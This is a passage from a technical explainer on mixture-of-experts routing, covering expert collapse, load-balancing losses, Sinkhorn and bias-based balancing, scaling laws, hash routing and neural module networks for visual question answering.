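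Collapse also happens in large networks. Shazeer and colleagues trained a language model with 256 experts and ran four per position, so the average expert processed 1.6% of positions. Without balancing, the busiest expert had 17.8 times the average load, or about 28% of positions. The model's perplexity was 39.8, against 35.6 with balancing. A model with 32 experts reached 39.7, so collapse eliminated the gain from having eight times as many.

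Once an expert has fallen behind, the softmax slows its return. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, analyse a router with soft selection. For two experts, the weight p of the neglected one changes at the rate

dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²Δ

where Δ measures how much the error would fall if weight moved to that expert. The weight enters twice because a small weight shrinks the correction to the expert's score and also shrinks the effect of any change in that score. With a constant Δ of 1, the weight takes 6.6 units of time to climb from 0.1 to one half, 54 from 0.01 and 506 from 0.001. Recovery can be much faster with more than two experts. If the experts with the most weight are also the ones whose weight does the most harm, the recovery time grows only with the logarithm of 1/p.

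Xu and colleagues also prove that when the experts train along with the router towards a single correct answer, no expert's weight falls to zero. But the final weight can still be tiny, and if the experts learn slowly, the router can look collapsed for a long time.

Their experiment used a six-layer language model with eight experts per layer and no balancing loss. In each middle layer, they pushed one expert's average weight down to between 0.5% and 4%, continued training for 1,024 steps and timed its return to 5%. Recovery took 796 steps on average, counting experts that never recovered as 1,024. In a matched copy, they averaged the router corrections that the suppressed expert and a leading competitor received from one class of news text, so that this class could no longer favour either. Recovery then took 44 steps longer, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 57. The effect is clear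 but small, and they measured it only in experts they had deliberately suppressed. They checked the predicted recovery times only in numerical simulations of their equations.

Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, reduces the feedback loop to two experts whose scores grow with use and decay over time. The model shows hysteresis, so an imbalance can persist after the conditions that caused it are gone. Kiselev offers the model as one possible mechanism.

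### The flexibility dilemma

Rosenbaum and colleagues place collapse at one end of the "flexibility dilemma". Flexibility means how finely the router can divide the inputs. If the router puts all inputs in one group, the network underfits, because one module has to serve inputs that need different treatment. If every training example has its own route, the network overfits by learning the noise in the data.

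Their example of overfitting has noisy points scattered around a single line. Three modules multiply their input by 3, 0.1 and 0.8, and the router can chain up to three of them, which gives 19 different slopes. Suppose the true slope is 0.75, but noise puts one point on a slope of 0.64 and another on 0.9. The router can fit both exactly by sending the first point through the 0.8 module twice and the second through 3, 3 and 0.1. Fitting a single line would have averaged out the noise. Rosenbaum and colleagues think this explains why their earlier networks, which routed by task label, did not overfit, since the router could not choose a separate route for one example when many shared its label.

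Some evidence supports the overfitting half of the argument. In *ST-MoE* (2022), Zoph, Bello and colleagues fine-tuned a mixture of experts and a dense model, with matched computation per example, on two language tasks. The mixture fitted the training data faster on both. On new data, it beat the dense model by several points on the task with about 138,000 training examples but did worse on the task with 250. The mixture also had many more parameters, so this comparison cannot separate their effect from that of routing.

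Dividing the training data among many experts did little harm when there was plenty of it. Shazeer and colleagues trained on about 100 billion words and found that perplexity fell from 35.3 with 256 experts to 28.9 with 65,536, then rose to 29.2 with 131,072.

The explanation of collapse is less convincing. In the two-line example, the router can tell the lines apart but still collapses. Shazeer and colleagues used the same router with and without load balancing, and the load was badly uneven only without it. A router can therefore be flexible enough to separate the inputs and still fail to do so, in which case making it more flexible would not help.

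### Noise and balancing losses

Rosenbaum and colleagues list several remedies for collapse from work on routing networks, including slower learning for the router and routing by task label. Another remedy adds a reward of αC(a)/t for choosing module a, where C(a) is the module's recent share of choices and t is the length of the route. A positive α encourages modules to be shared, but can itself lead to collapse. Later work made α negative to reward variety.

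One remedy for mixture-of-experts layers is the random noise that Shazeer and colleagues add to the router's scores. If the noise on each score has a standard deviation of 1, expert 2 in the toy layer overtakes expert 1 about 24% of the time, even though its score before noise is one point lower. They also initialize the router's parameters to zero, so noise alone decides the first routes and the load starts roughly even.

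They combined the noise with two penalties. An expert's importance is the sum of its routing weights over a batch of inputs, and the importance loss is

L = w × CV(importance)²

Here w is a coefficient the designers choose, and CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation across experts divided by the mean. If every input in a batch produced the toy layer's top-2 weights of 0.731, 0.269, 0 and 0, the squared CV would be 1.43. If all experts had equal importance, it would be zero.

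Equal importance does not guarantee equal work, since one expert may get a few inputs with large weights and another many inputs with small ones. The second penalty, the load loss, has the same form but uses the number of inputs each expert receives. A count has no useful derivative, so Shazeer and colleagues replaced it with the sum of each expert's probabilities of being selected if its noise were drawn again:

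P(x, i) = Φ((sᵢ − threshold) / σᵢ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σᵢ is the size of the noise, and the threshold is the k-th highest noisy score among the other experts.

| Coefficient on importance | Coefficient on load | Perplexity | Busiest expert's load ÷ average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 39.8 | 17.80 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 35.6 | 1.47 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 35.7 | 1.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 35.7 | 1.37 |
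| 0.1 | 0.1 | 35.6 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 35.7 | 1.07 |

Any of these penalties prevented the damage. Stronger ones spread the load more evenly but did not improve predictions, so in this test, any balance beyond what was needed to prevent collapse benefited only the hardware.

The Switch Transformer merged the two penalties into one:

L = N Σᵢ fᵢ Pᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is that expert's average softmax weight. In the toy layer with perfect balance, the loss is 4 × 4 × (0.25 × 0.25) = 1. If every token had the toy scores and went to expert 1, the loss would be 4 × 1 × 0.644, or about 2.58. Designers multiply the loss by a small coefficient, such as 0.01, and add it to the prediction error.

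The value of this loss can mislead, because if all the weights were nearly equal, with expert 1 slightly ahead for every token, every token would go to expert 1 and the loss would still be about 1. The gradient still pushes in the right direction, because training treats fᵢ as a constant and lowers the scores of busy experts. Yoon and colleagues derive the gradient, which for the collapsed toy layer is 0.92 for expert 1 and −0.61, −0.22 and −0.08 for the others. Training therefore lowers expert 1's score. It raises expert 2's score the most because expert 2 has the next-highest weight, whether or not it would give a good answer.

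Many models also use the router z-loss, which Zoph and colleagues introduced in *ST-MoE*:

L = average over tokens of (log Σᵢ exp(sᵢ))²

This loss penalises large scores rather than uneven loads. For the toy scores, the sum of exponentials is 11.5, its logarithm is 2.44 and the loss is 5.95. Subtracting 2.44 from every score brings the loss to zero without changing the routing weights. Keeping the scores small matters because computers round large numbers more coarsely. Suppose ten experts have a score of 128 and an eleventh has 128.5. The eleventh expert's weight should be 0.142, but a common 16-bit format rounds 128.5 to 128, which lowers the weight to 0.091.

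In Zoph and colleagues' stability tests, four of six runs without the z-loss were stable, compared with all three runs with it, and prediction quality did not suffer. This is weak evidence, because at that rate three runs without the z-loss would all be stable about 30% of the time. In a later comparison in *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024), the model trained with the z-loss had fewer spikes in its error and better final results, but its training throughput was about 2% lower.

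### Balancing by assignment or bias

Another approach builds balance into the choice of experts. BASE layers, introduced by Lewis and colleagues in 2021, treat routing as an assignment problem, choosing an expert for each token so that the total score is as high as possible and every expert gets the same number of tokens. For the six tokens of "The old clock stopped at noon", with the routing weights from the earlier table, the best balanced assignment sends "The" and "old" to expert 1, "clock" and "at" to expert 2, and "stopped" and "noon" to expert 3. The layer drops no tokens, but it sends "stopped" to the expert with the lowest weight for that token, 0.25.

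The Sinkhorn algorithm finds a softer version of this assignment. It starts with the table of exponentiated scores, rescales each column so that every expert has the same total, rescales each row so that every token's weights sum to one, and repeats until both conditions hold. Suppose token A has weights of 0.9 and 0.1 for two experts, and token B has 0.6 and 0.4. The weights converge to 0.71 and 0.29 for A and 0.29 and 0.71 for B. Token B now goes to expert 2, although its router score was higher for expert 1.

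Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Sinkhorn Routing for Improved Sparse Mixture of Experts*, use the Sinkhorn algorithm on only 0.1% to 1% of training steps and ordinary softmax routing on the rest. The softmax steps are needed to train the router, because the Sinkhorn assignment gives its parameters no gradient. Spreading a batch of training tokens evenly across experts makes sense because the batch resembles the whole data set. The researchers turn the balancing off after training because spreading a single token evenly would give every expert the same weight, regardless of the scores.

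They compared methods on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with and without a technique called momentum.

| Method | Perplexity | Perplexity with momentum | Extra training time without momentum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No balancing | 35.55 | 33.71 | none |
| Balancing loss | 34.95 | 34.49 | 2.0% |
| Balancing loss and z-loss | 35.09 | 34.24 | 2.1% |
| Balancing loss and learned noise | 35.07 | 34.08 | 2.5% |
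| Earlier Sinkhorn router | 35.32 | 34.31 | 72.5% |
| Selective Sinkhorn with noise | 34.37 | 33.22 | 0.6% |

The selective version did best in both settings. With momentum, all the older balancing methods did worse than no balancing, so whether balancing helps depends on the rest of the design.

The bias method removes the extra loss and keeps ordinary top-k routing. Wang, Gao and colleagues proposed it in 2024 because the gradient of a balancing loss can pull against the gradient of the prediction error, and DeepSeek-V3 uses it. The layer runs the k experts with the highest values of

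sᵢ + bᵢ

where bᵢ is a bias for each expert. It computes the routing weights from the original scores sᵢ. During training, the program lowers the bias of experts that have recently had too many tokens and raises the bias of those that have had too few. In the toy layer, a bias of −2.5 on expert 1 would make top-2 routing run experts 2 and 3, with weights of 0.731 and 0.269.

### Balance without specialisation

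A router that ignored its input and picked experts at random would spread the load almost perfectly, because balance describes how many tokens each expert gets, not which ones. Xu and colleagues point out that the total load can also stay even when each input puts nearly all its weight on one expert, provided that different inputs favour different experts.

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Routing in Gradient Space*, measured load balance and expert specialization in models that learned five to eight text-classification tasks at once. For each expert, they calculated what they call purity, the share of its training signal that came from its dominant task. Adding balancing losses evened out the load but barely changed purity.

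Their alternative groups training examples that push the parameters in similar directions. For each expert, it adds up the gradients of the examples the expert receives, squares the length of the sum and divides by the number of examples. It then adds these scores across experts. Suppose three gradients have length 1, the first two have an inner product of 0.9, and the other pairs have inner products of 0.2. Putting the first two together and the third alone scores 2.9, while either other pairing scores 2.2. A method that looked only for conflicting gradients would not distinguish these groupings, because none of the gradients conflict.

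In each of two main sets of tests, Li and colleagues' method raised average validation accuracy by about one percentage point over training without a routing objective. It also gave the highest purity in the tests with a frozen base model. The higher purity is unsurprising because each gradient came from a group of examples from a single task. The accuracy gain is better evidence that load balance does not capture everything that matters in routing, though only for classification tasks with known labels.

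### Balancing over small batches

Balancing can also prevent specialisation, depending on how many tokens it covers. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that common training software computes the Switch loss separately on each processor and then averages the results. Each processor holds a micro-batch of only a few texts, often all from the same domain.

Suppose one processor has code and another has prose, and a router with two experts sends all the code to expert 1 and all the prose to expert 2, with weights near one. Computed over both processors together, the load is exactly even and the load-balancing loss is 1. Computed on each processor separately, the loss is 2 × 1 × 1 = 2, the highest possible, because each processor uses only one expert. The average of the two separate losses is also 2, so training on it pushes the router to send both code and prose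 to each expert.

The fix is to add up the token counts across processors before computing the loss, which requires sending only one number per expert. If the processors together still hold too few texts, the program accumulates the counts over several micro-batches. Qiu and colleagues compared the two methods in models of three sizes.

| Total and active parameters | Training tokens | Perplexity, micro-batch | Perplexity, wider balancing | School maths, micro-batch | School maths, wider balancing |
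| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.4 and 0.6 billion | 120 billion | 8.17 | 8.04 | 13.6% | 15.3% |
| 3.4 and 0.6 billion | 400 billion | 7.35 | 7.20 | 21.3% | 25.4% |
| 15 and 2.5 billion | 400 billion | 5.78 | 5.60 | 48.1% | 54.3% |
| 43 and 6.6 billion | 120 billion | 5.86 | 5.78 | 42.1% | 46.3% |

Wider balancing helped every time. To test whether this was only because more tokens give a less noisy estimate of the load, Qiu and colleagues computed the loss on random tokens from the whole batch, using only as many as a micro-batch contains. The smallest model's perplexity was 8.04, the same as with full wider balancing, so the benefit came from the variety of the texts rather than the number of tokens. Reducing the strength of the micro-batch loss did not close the gap with wider balancing.

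The experts also came to differ more in the text they processed. With micro-batch balancing, no expert processed more than 15% of the tokens in any of the three domains shown. With wider balancing, many experts processed over 20% of the mathematical text. The router often sent Chinese legal and literary texts to many of the same experts, and code to others. Qiu and colleagues counted how often the experts ran but did not test what they do, so the results do not show that the experts perform different functions.

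In a run of 100,000 steps, switching to wider balancing at step 10,000 gave only about half the gain of using it from the start. Routes seem to settle early, which is consistent with the feedback loop that causes collapse.

Balancing over more tokens slowed training of the largest model by 5.8%, mostly because individual processors had uneven loads. Adding back a micro-batch loss at 1% of the main loss's strength reduced the slowdown to 2.6%, with little effect on quality. The bias method also worked better when it counted tokens over the whole batch instead of in micro-batches, which lowered its perplexity in the smallest model from 8.52 to 8.08, close to the balancing loss's 8.04.

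### Routers designed not to collapse

Some recent designs try to remove the cause of collapse instead of correcting the load. *Raw-Routed Mixture of Adapters* (2026) identifies a second feedback loop, in models that forecast time series. The router usually reads a representation that earlier layers produce. When one expert leads, training also adjusts those layers, and the representation shifts to favour that expert. The paper proves that this loop disappears if the router reads the raw input instead, because the routing weights no longer depend on the earlier layers. The first loop remains, so if one expert is better on every input, the router still moves all the weight to it. The experts therefore also have to be good at different inputs.

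Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Eigenvectors of Experts are Training-free Non-collapsing Routers*, use "collapse" more broadly, to cover routers whose scores for different experts rise and fall together and experts that become redundant. They tested ten trained language models with 4 to 120 billion parameters and found collapse in all of them, to varying degrees.

Their remedy, which needs no training, extracts the main eigenvectors of each expert's parameter matrices and scores a token by how well it lines up with them. The final routing weights mix these scores, after a softmax, with the learned router's weights in proportions α and 1 − α. They prove that this shrinks the covariance between two experts' scores by a factor of (1 − α)², so an equal mix cuts it to a quarter. The proof assumes that the new scores are uncorrelated with each other and with the old ones, and it mixes raw scores, whereas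 the method mixes softmax weights. A smaller covariance is also little evidence of better routing by itself, since halving every learned score would cut it to a quarter too without changing which experts run.

On eight reasoning benchmarks, the method raised the average score of GPT-OSS-20B from 48.8 to 55.2 while keeping all its experts. But the unmodified model did very badly in this set-up, scoring 19.8% on OpenBookQA, where guessing among the four options would score 25%. Do and colleagues also chose α using data from each task. The gains may therefore come partly from repairing a poor test set-up, and they are weak evidence that collapse was holding the model back.

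## What hard selection saves, and whether learned routing helps

Load balancing keeps the chips evenly busy. How much hard selection saves depends on whether the scarce resource is computation, memory or the connections between chips.

### The cost of one layer

The example layer has 64 experts, eight on each of eight chips, and processes tokens of 4,096 numbers. Each expert compresses a token to 2,048 numbers and expands it back, which takes about 16.8 million parameters. Every parameter takes up two bytes. The table compares soft selection that blends the experts' outputs, top-4 routing, and a dense block with as many parameters as four experts, small enough for every chip to keep a copy.

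| | Soft selection | Top-4 routing | Dense block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters stored | 1.07 billion | 1.07 billion | 67 million |
| Memory | 2.1 GB | 2.1 GB | 0.13 GB |
| FLOPs per token | 2.1 billion | 0.13 billion | 0.13 billion |
| Data sent between chips per token | 115 KB | 48 KB | none |

Top-4 routing cuts computation to a sixteenth of what running every expert would take, but it saves no memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. It uses the same computation as the dense block and 16 times the memory. SMEAR and Soft MoE also cut computation, but they too have to store every expert.

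Top-4 routing reduces communication much less than computation. Soft selection sends each 8 KB token to the seven other chips, and each chip sends back the weighted sum of its experts' outputs. Four experts picked at random sit on about three of the other chips on average, so top-4 routing makes about three round trips instead of seven. Per unit of computation, it sends nearly seven times as much data as soft selection, and the chips can end up waiting for data.

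Some designers accept more traffic between devices in return for an even load. *Intern-S1-Pro* divides its experts into eight groups, one per device, and runs the highest-scoring expert in each group. If the toy layer's experts 1 and 2 formed one group and 3 and 4 another, the layer would run experts 1 and 3 instead of 1 and 2. Every device then gets the same number of tokens, but each token must be sent to all eight devices.

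The saving can also disappear in practice. Rokah, Veress and colleagues (2026) tested soft and hard selection at equal size in *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision*. They trained three versions of an image classifier with 11.4 million parameters on CIFAR-10, changing only the final part, which picks the category.

| Final part | Validation accuracy | Milliseconds per batch, graphics chip | Milliseconds per batch, ordinary processor |
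| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense | 87.86% | 9.14 | 70.45 |
| Eight experts, soft selection | 88.24% | 9.29 | 70.79 |
| Eight experts, top-2 routing | 88.16% | 13.86 | 73.01 |

The two kinds of selection differ by 0.08 points, or eight images in ten thousand. Top-2 routing should need a quarter of the expert computation, yet it was the slowest version on both processors, and all three versions used the same peak memory on the GPU. Rokah and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the extra steps of scoring, selecting and reassembling, which suit the hardware less well than one large multiplication. Their test could hardly have shown a speed-up, though, because by a rough count the final part holds only 2% of the network's parameters, which left little computation to save.

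Cheng and colleagues' larger comparison, described earlier, also found no general advantage for soft selection, and most of SMEAR's lead on fine-tuned language models came from a single dataset. At equal size, the choice between soft and hard selection seems to affect computation more than accuracy.

### Whether the gain fades as models grow

Extra experts use memory, so they have to improve predictions enough to be worth storing. Researchers estimate the improvement with scaling laws, formulas that are fitted to many training runs and predict a model's loss from its size and the length of its training.

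Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, fitted one to 168 models, some dense and the others with 2 to 512 experts in every second feed-forward block:

log L = a log N + b log Ê + c log N log Ê + d

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters used per token, and logarithms are base 10. Ê is the number of experts, adjusted to level off as the number grows, so that 64 experts count as about 54 and 512 as about 195. For the best of the three routing methods, a version of BASE layers that uses the Sinkhorn algorithm, b is −0.108 and c is 0.009.

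Collecting the terms that contain Ê gives a slope of b + c log N. At 100 million parameters per token the slope is about −0.036, so a tenfold increase in Ê lowers the loss by 8%. At 10 billion it is −0.018, and the reduction is 4%. The slope reaches zero when log N = −b/c, or about 12. Clark and colleagues put this cutoff at 937 billion parameters for their best method and at 83 and 85 billion for the other two. They recommended routing for models that use up to 1.3 billion parameters per token.

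All of these models were trained on 130 billion tokens, regardless of size. That is far too little for a model with hundreds of billions of active parameters, and Clark and colleagues expected the cutoffs to rise with longer training.

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, let the amount of training vary and also changed the size of the experts. Their granularity, G, is the width of an ordinary feed-forward block divided by the width of one expert. With G = 16, a token runs 16 experts that are each a sixteenth of the usual size, so the active parameters stay the same but the router has more combinations to choose from. Their law, fitted to over 100 runs, is

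L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

Here N is the total number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted values include g = 2.1, γ = 0.58, a = 18.1 and α = 0.115. For a model with 64 billion total parameters, raising G from 1 to 16 lowers the predicted loss by about 0.10.

Smaller experts also require more routing computation, since the router has to score more of them. In a small model, G = 8 gave the best results for a given training time, because at G = 16 the extra routing computation outweighed the gain. The best granularity rises with model size, from 8 at 100 million active parameters to 64 at 300 billion.

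When training length and granularity are both optimized, the advantage of mixtures of experts over dense models grows with the training budget. Krajewski and colleagues estimate that a mixture of experts trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs matches a dense model trained with 20 times as many, and that the factor passes 40 beyond 10²⁵. Their largest model had 3.7 billion parameters, so the second figure is a long extrapolation. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) also finds that the advantage grows with the budget, but estimates a much smaller factor, a little over seven at 10²² FLOPs with 3.1% of the experts active.

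These estimates put no limit on memory. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) adds a memory limit, using over 280 runs with full-sized experts and one expert per token. The table gives the best number of experts according to its law, where 1 means a dense model.

| Training budget | 24 GB of memory | 80 GB | 640 GB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²¹ FLOPs | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
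| 10²² FLOPs | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ FLOPs | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ FLOPs | 1 | 1 | 16 |

When memory is fixed, a developer with a large enough training budget does better with a dense model, which uses every stored parameter on every token. With a small budget, a mixture of experts can do better even at the same total size. Ludziejewski and colleagues trained a dense model with 1.1 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models of the same total size with two and four experts. The expert models needed 36% and 61% fewer FLOPs per token, so they could train on more text with the same budget, and they reached a lower loss. This advantage depends on having more text to train on. The bottom rows of the table are extrapolations, as the largest model in the experiments had 5 billion parameters.

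Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, reached the same conclusion using a different approach. With no limit on total parameters, the best share of inactive experts approached 100% at every compute budget they tried. When they fixed the total, the best share was higher for larger models and lower for larger budgets.

Abnar and colleagues also found a problem that the scaling laws do not capture, because they predict only the training loss. On reading comprehension, models with fewer active parameters did worse than denser models with the same training loss. The other three groups of tasks showed no such gap. Abnar and colleagues suspect that the sparser models do too little computation per token for reading comprehension, but did not confirm it.

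Two studies seem to disagree about whether there is a best ratio of total to active parameters. Wan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, trained more than 670 models and found that the loss was lowest, and nearly flat, between 18 and 25 total parameters per active one. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, found that the loss kept falling up to the sparsest models in their fitted range, which had about 67 total parameters per active one.

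The two studies varied different things. Wan and colleagues always picked 8 of 288 experts and changed the ratio by moving parameters between the experts and the rest of the network. By their formula, the experts hold about 55% to 77% of the active parameters at ratios of 18 to 25. Their optimum is therefore a balance between experts and attention, not a limit on how many experts are useful.

Sarkar and colleagues at Amazon do find an optimal sparsity once they account for the speed a real cluster can reach. Very sparse models spend so much time moving data that the chips run at a smaller fraction of their peak speed. In one example, with four machines and five days of training, the plan that was best in theory could not finish in time if the model stored more than about 25 parameters per active one. Choosing the model to suit that cluster lowered the predicted loss by 0.031, which reduces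 perplexity by about 3%.

So the 2022 conclusion no longer holds, because the gain from experts does not fade with size when the amount of training grows too. Memory and communication set the practical limit. The size of the gain is less certain, and estimates range from about seven to more than 20 times in computation. Some of the disagreement may come from training settings, since *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) reports that the best learning rate and batch size change with the share of the model that is active.

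The largest open models now store more parameters for each active one, as the later laws imply they should. Mixtral stored 3.6 for each active parameter in 2023, while Mistral Large 4, A.X K2 and Kimi K3, all from 2026, store between 20 and 27.

### Routing without a learned router

Adding experts could improve predictions simply by adding parameters, even if the router assigned tokens to them badly. One way to test this is to remove the learned router. *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2021) replaces it with a lookup table that assigns each token in the vocabulary to one expert before training starts, so the word "clock" goes to the same expert in every sentence.

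They trained models on Reddit conversations with 64 experts in one layer. The table gives the perplexity for different ways of picking the expert.

| How the layer picks an expert | Perplexity |
| --- | --- |
| No experts (dense model) | 24.90 |
| Learned router (Switch Transformer) | 23.65 |
| Random expert for each vocabulary token | 23.22 |
| Table that also evens out the load | 23.16 |
| Same expert for similar tokens | 23.90 |
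| Different experts for similar tokens | 23.17 |
| Previous token instead of the current one | 24.16 |
| Position in the text | 25.07 |
| The next token, which the model is meant to predict | 1.97 |

The random table beat the learned router, and sending similar tokens to the same expert worked worse than spreading them across experts. Roller and colleagues suggest that similar tokens need the finest distinctions, which are easier to make if the tokens go to different experts. Routing still has to depend on a token's content, because routing by position was no better than having no experts. Position was more useful for images, where assigning experts by position gave more than half of the gain over the dense model in the Soft MoE ablation.

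The last row shows routing on the actual next token, a test of how much information a route can carry. With 64 experts and a vocabulary of 8,008 tokens, knowing which expert ran narrows the next token to about 125 possibilities, and the layer nearly solves the task. Routing on another model's prediction of the next token instead gave a perplexity of 25.02, so the gain came from leaking the answer.

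Learned routing did better than hashing under some conditions. With 16 experts in each of five layers, the Switch router reached 23.00 with a well-chosen balancing loss, against 23.21 for hashing. On Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of about 268,000 tokens, it reached 31.76 against 32.32. With the 8,008-token vocabulary, hashing was slightly better. Hashing probably works less well when most entries in its lookup table are rare words.

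Clark and colleagues give stronger evidence for learned routing, because they compared the methods at many sizes. Their Sinkhorn router beat hashing at every size. Hashing was also one of the two methods with the much lower cutoff of 83 billion parameters. Clark and colleagues routed every second feed-forward block, whereas most of Roller and colleagues' tests routed a single layer. Together, the results suggest that a good learned router is worth having in large models with many routed layers, but that models can get much of the benefit of experts without one.

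Freezing the router is a less drastic change than hashing. *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) compares three routers on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, in two configurations. Lower scores are better.

| Router | First configuration | Second configuration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained as usual | 24.98 | 22.63 |
| Random at the start, then frozen | 24.59 | 22.69 |
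| New random parameters at every step | 26.43 | 26.88 |

The frozen router did about as well as the trained one, and the constantly changing one did much worse. The experts need a stable assignment, so that each one keeps getting the same kind of token. The frozen router is not quite a random rule, however, because it scores a representation from the earlier layers, and training can still change the routes by changing that representation.

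Other experiments disrupt the routing after training. In *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021), the researchers replaced the routers in several consecutive layers of a trained image model with random ones, and its performance fell severely. This shows that the trained experts are not interchangeable, but not that the learned groups were good, since a network trained with a random lookup table would presumably also fail if its table were scrambled. The loss in performance can be small if the experts can adapt. *Efficient Data Driven Mixture-of-Expert Extraction from Trained Networks* (2025) reports a difference of only 2.4 points between random routing and routing by similarity, in experts cut out of an image model and then trained further.

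These results weaken the claim that routers work by finding meaningful groups of inputs. Experts do come to depend on the tokens they get, but an arbitrary grouping by word can match a learned one in small models, and a grouping by similarity can do worse than an arbitrary one. So a lower loss is not evidence that the router has found natural categories. Yoon and colleagues showed that trained routes are often far from the best available on hard tokens.

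Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparse Routing Help?*, a theoretical paper from November, asked how accurately the individual experts can be recovered from data if distinct experts really did generate it. Two experts that give similar answers on the same inputs are hard to tell apart, because an error in one can cancel an error in the other. Let Δ be the smallest average difference between any two experts, k the total number of experts, K the number that run on each input, and n the number of examples. The paper's bounds on the error in recovering an expert are proportional to

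soft selection: Δ^−(2k−2) × √(log n / n)

top-K routing: Δ^−(2K−2) × √(log n / n)

With eight experts, halving Δ multiplies the bound by 2¹⁴ (about 16,000) for soft selection and by four for top-2 routing. The bound for top-1 routing does not depend on Δ.

The advantage is narrower than it appears from these numbers. The bounds for hard selection cover each expert only on the inputs where it runs, and nobody has proved that the true errors grow as fast as the bounds. The theory also assumes that the model has the right number of experts and that training finds the best possible fit. Finally, the error in the overall prediction shrinks at the same rate no matter how similar the experts are, so a model can predict well without recovering the experts that produced the data.

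## Networks that assemble a sequence of modules

A language model with mixture-of-experts layers picks experts at every layer, but the layers come in a fixed order and each has its own experts. In routing networks and related designs, the order of modules also depends on the input, so the network can run a different sequence for different questions or tasks. This makes the modules more like functions that a computer program can call in different orders. It also makes the router harder to train, because an early choice changes the input to every later choice.

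### From a question to a layout

Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, assembled modules into networks that answer questions about pictures. Most of the modules exchange heat maps, which mark how relevant each part of the picture is. An "attend" module turns the picture into a heat map, "re-attend" turns one heat map into another, and "combine" merges two. The last module, which gives the answer, is "measure" for yes-or-no questions and "classify" for the rest.

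A standard grammar parser analyses the question "Is there a red shape above a circle?", and a few rules reduce the result to a nested expression, in effect is(and(red, above(circle))). Each word in the expression then becomes a module, which is "attend" if the word has no arguments, "re-attend" if it has one and "combine" if it has two. The outermost word instead becomes "measure" or "classify". Suppose the picture is a three-by-three grid with a red square at the top centre, a blue circle in the middle and a green triangle at the bottom left.

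| Step | Module | Input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | attend[red] | picture | map highlighting the top centre |
| 2 | attend[circle] | picture | map highlighting the middle |
| 3 | re-attend[above] | map from step 2 | map highlighting the top centre |
| 4 | combine[and] | maps from steps 1 and 3 | map highlighting the top centre |
| 5 | measure[is] | map from step 4 | "yes" |

If the red square were at the bottom, the maps from steps 1 and 3 would not overlap, so the combined map would be blank and the answer would be "no".

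The names in brackets only identify sets of parameters. Every question that mentions red uses the same attend[red] parameters, so the function that works best across those questions is one that locates red things. Nobody programs this behavior, and the training data contain only pictures, questions and answers. The routing is fixed and hard because the parser and the rules decide which modules run.

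Andreas and colleagues tested the design on SHAPES, a set of 244 yes-or-no questions about 15,616 pictures of coloured shapes. Always giving the more common answer scored 63.0%, a network without modules scored 65.3%, and the module network scored 90.6%. When they trained the module network without the longest questions, which need six modules, it still answered 89.7% of those questions correctly. The data set comes with a correct parse of every question, so these scores measure how well the modules work when the layout is right.

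The results were weaker on real photographs. On the VQA data set, which has more than 200,000 images, the modules alone scored 42.7%, compared with 48.8% for a simple recurrent network. Combining the modules with a recurrent network that read the whole question raised the score to 54.8%, about one point above the best earlier system. Many of the questions needed little reasoning, and the parser handled the harder ones badly. For example, it reduced "are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" to be(people, likely), omitting the reference to work.

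### Learning the layout

In *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (2016), Andreas and colleagues trained a layout predictor and the modules together, using only the answers as supervision. The predictor still had to choose from a short list of candidate layouts that came from the parser. This was a serious limitation on CLEVR, a collection of long questions about computer-generated scenes. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017) reports that the parser failed on many questions and fell back on a default layout that ignored their structure. For "What material is the big purple cylinder?", none of the fragments it produced mentioned the cylinder.

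*Learning to Reason* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2017) removes the parser. Its router is a recurrent network that reads the question and writes out a layout one module at a time, listing each module after the modules that feed it. The red-shape question, for example, could become "find, find, relocate, and, exist". The router makes a hard choice of modules, but each module's instructions are a blend of the question's words, with soft weights. A single "find" module now serves every word, and the weights determine what it looks for.

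Hu and colleagues trained the router with REINFORCE, using the error in the final answer. They compared training it from scratch with first training it to copy layouts that hand-written rules had derived from the programs behind the CLEVR questions.

| Method | CLEVR accuracy | Comparing two objects' colours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention network without modules | 68.5% | 55% |
| Original module network, rule-based layouts | 72.1% | 74.4% |
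| Learned layouts, from scratch | 69.0% | 53.9% |
| Learned layouts, copying the rules | 78.9% | 52.5% |
| Learned layouts, copying and then searching | 83.7% | 82.8% |

Layouts learned from scratch barely beat the network without modules and did little better than guessing on questions that compare two objects. People had to supply good layouts first, which search could then improve. In one example, the search added a module that removed empty background from a heat map before a comparison. On the VQA photographs, the full method scored 64.9%, compared with 64.7% for a leading system without modules, a much smaller gain than on CLEVR.

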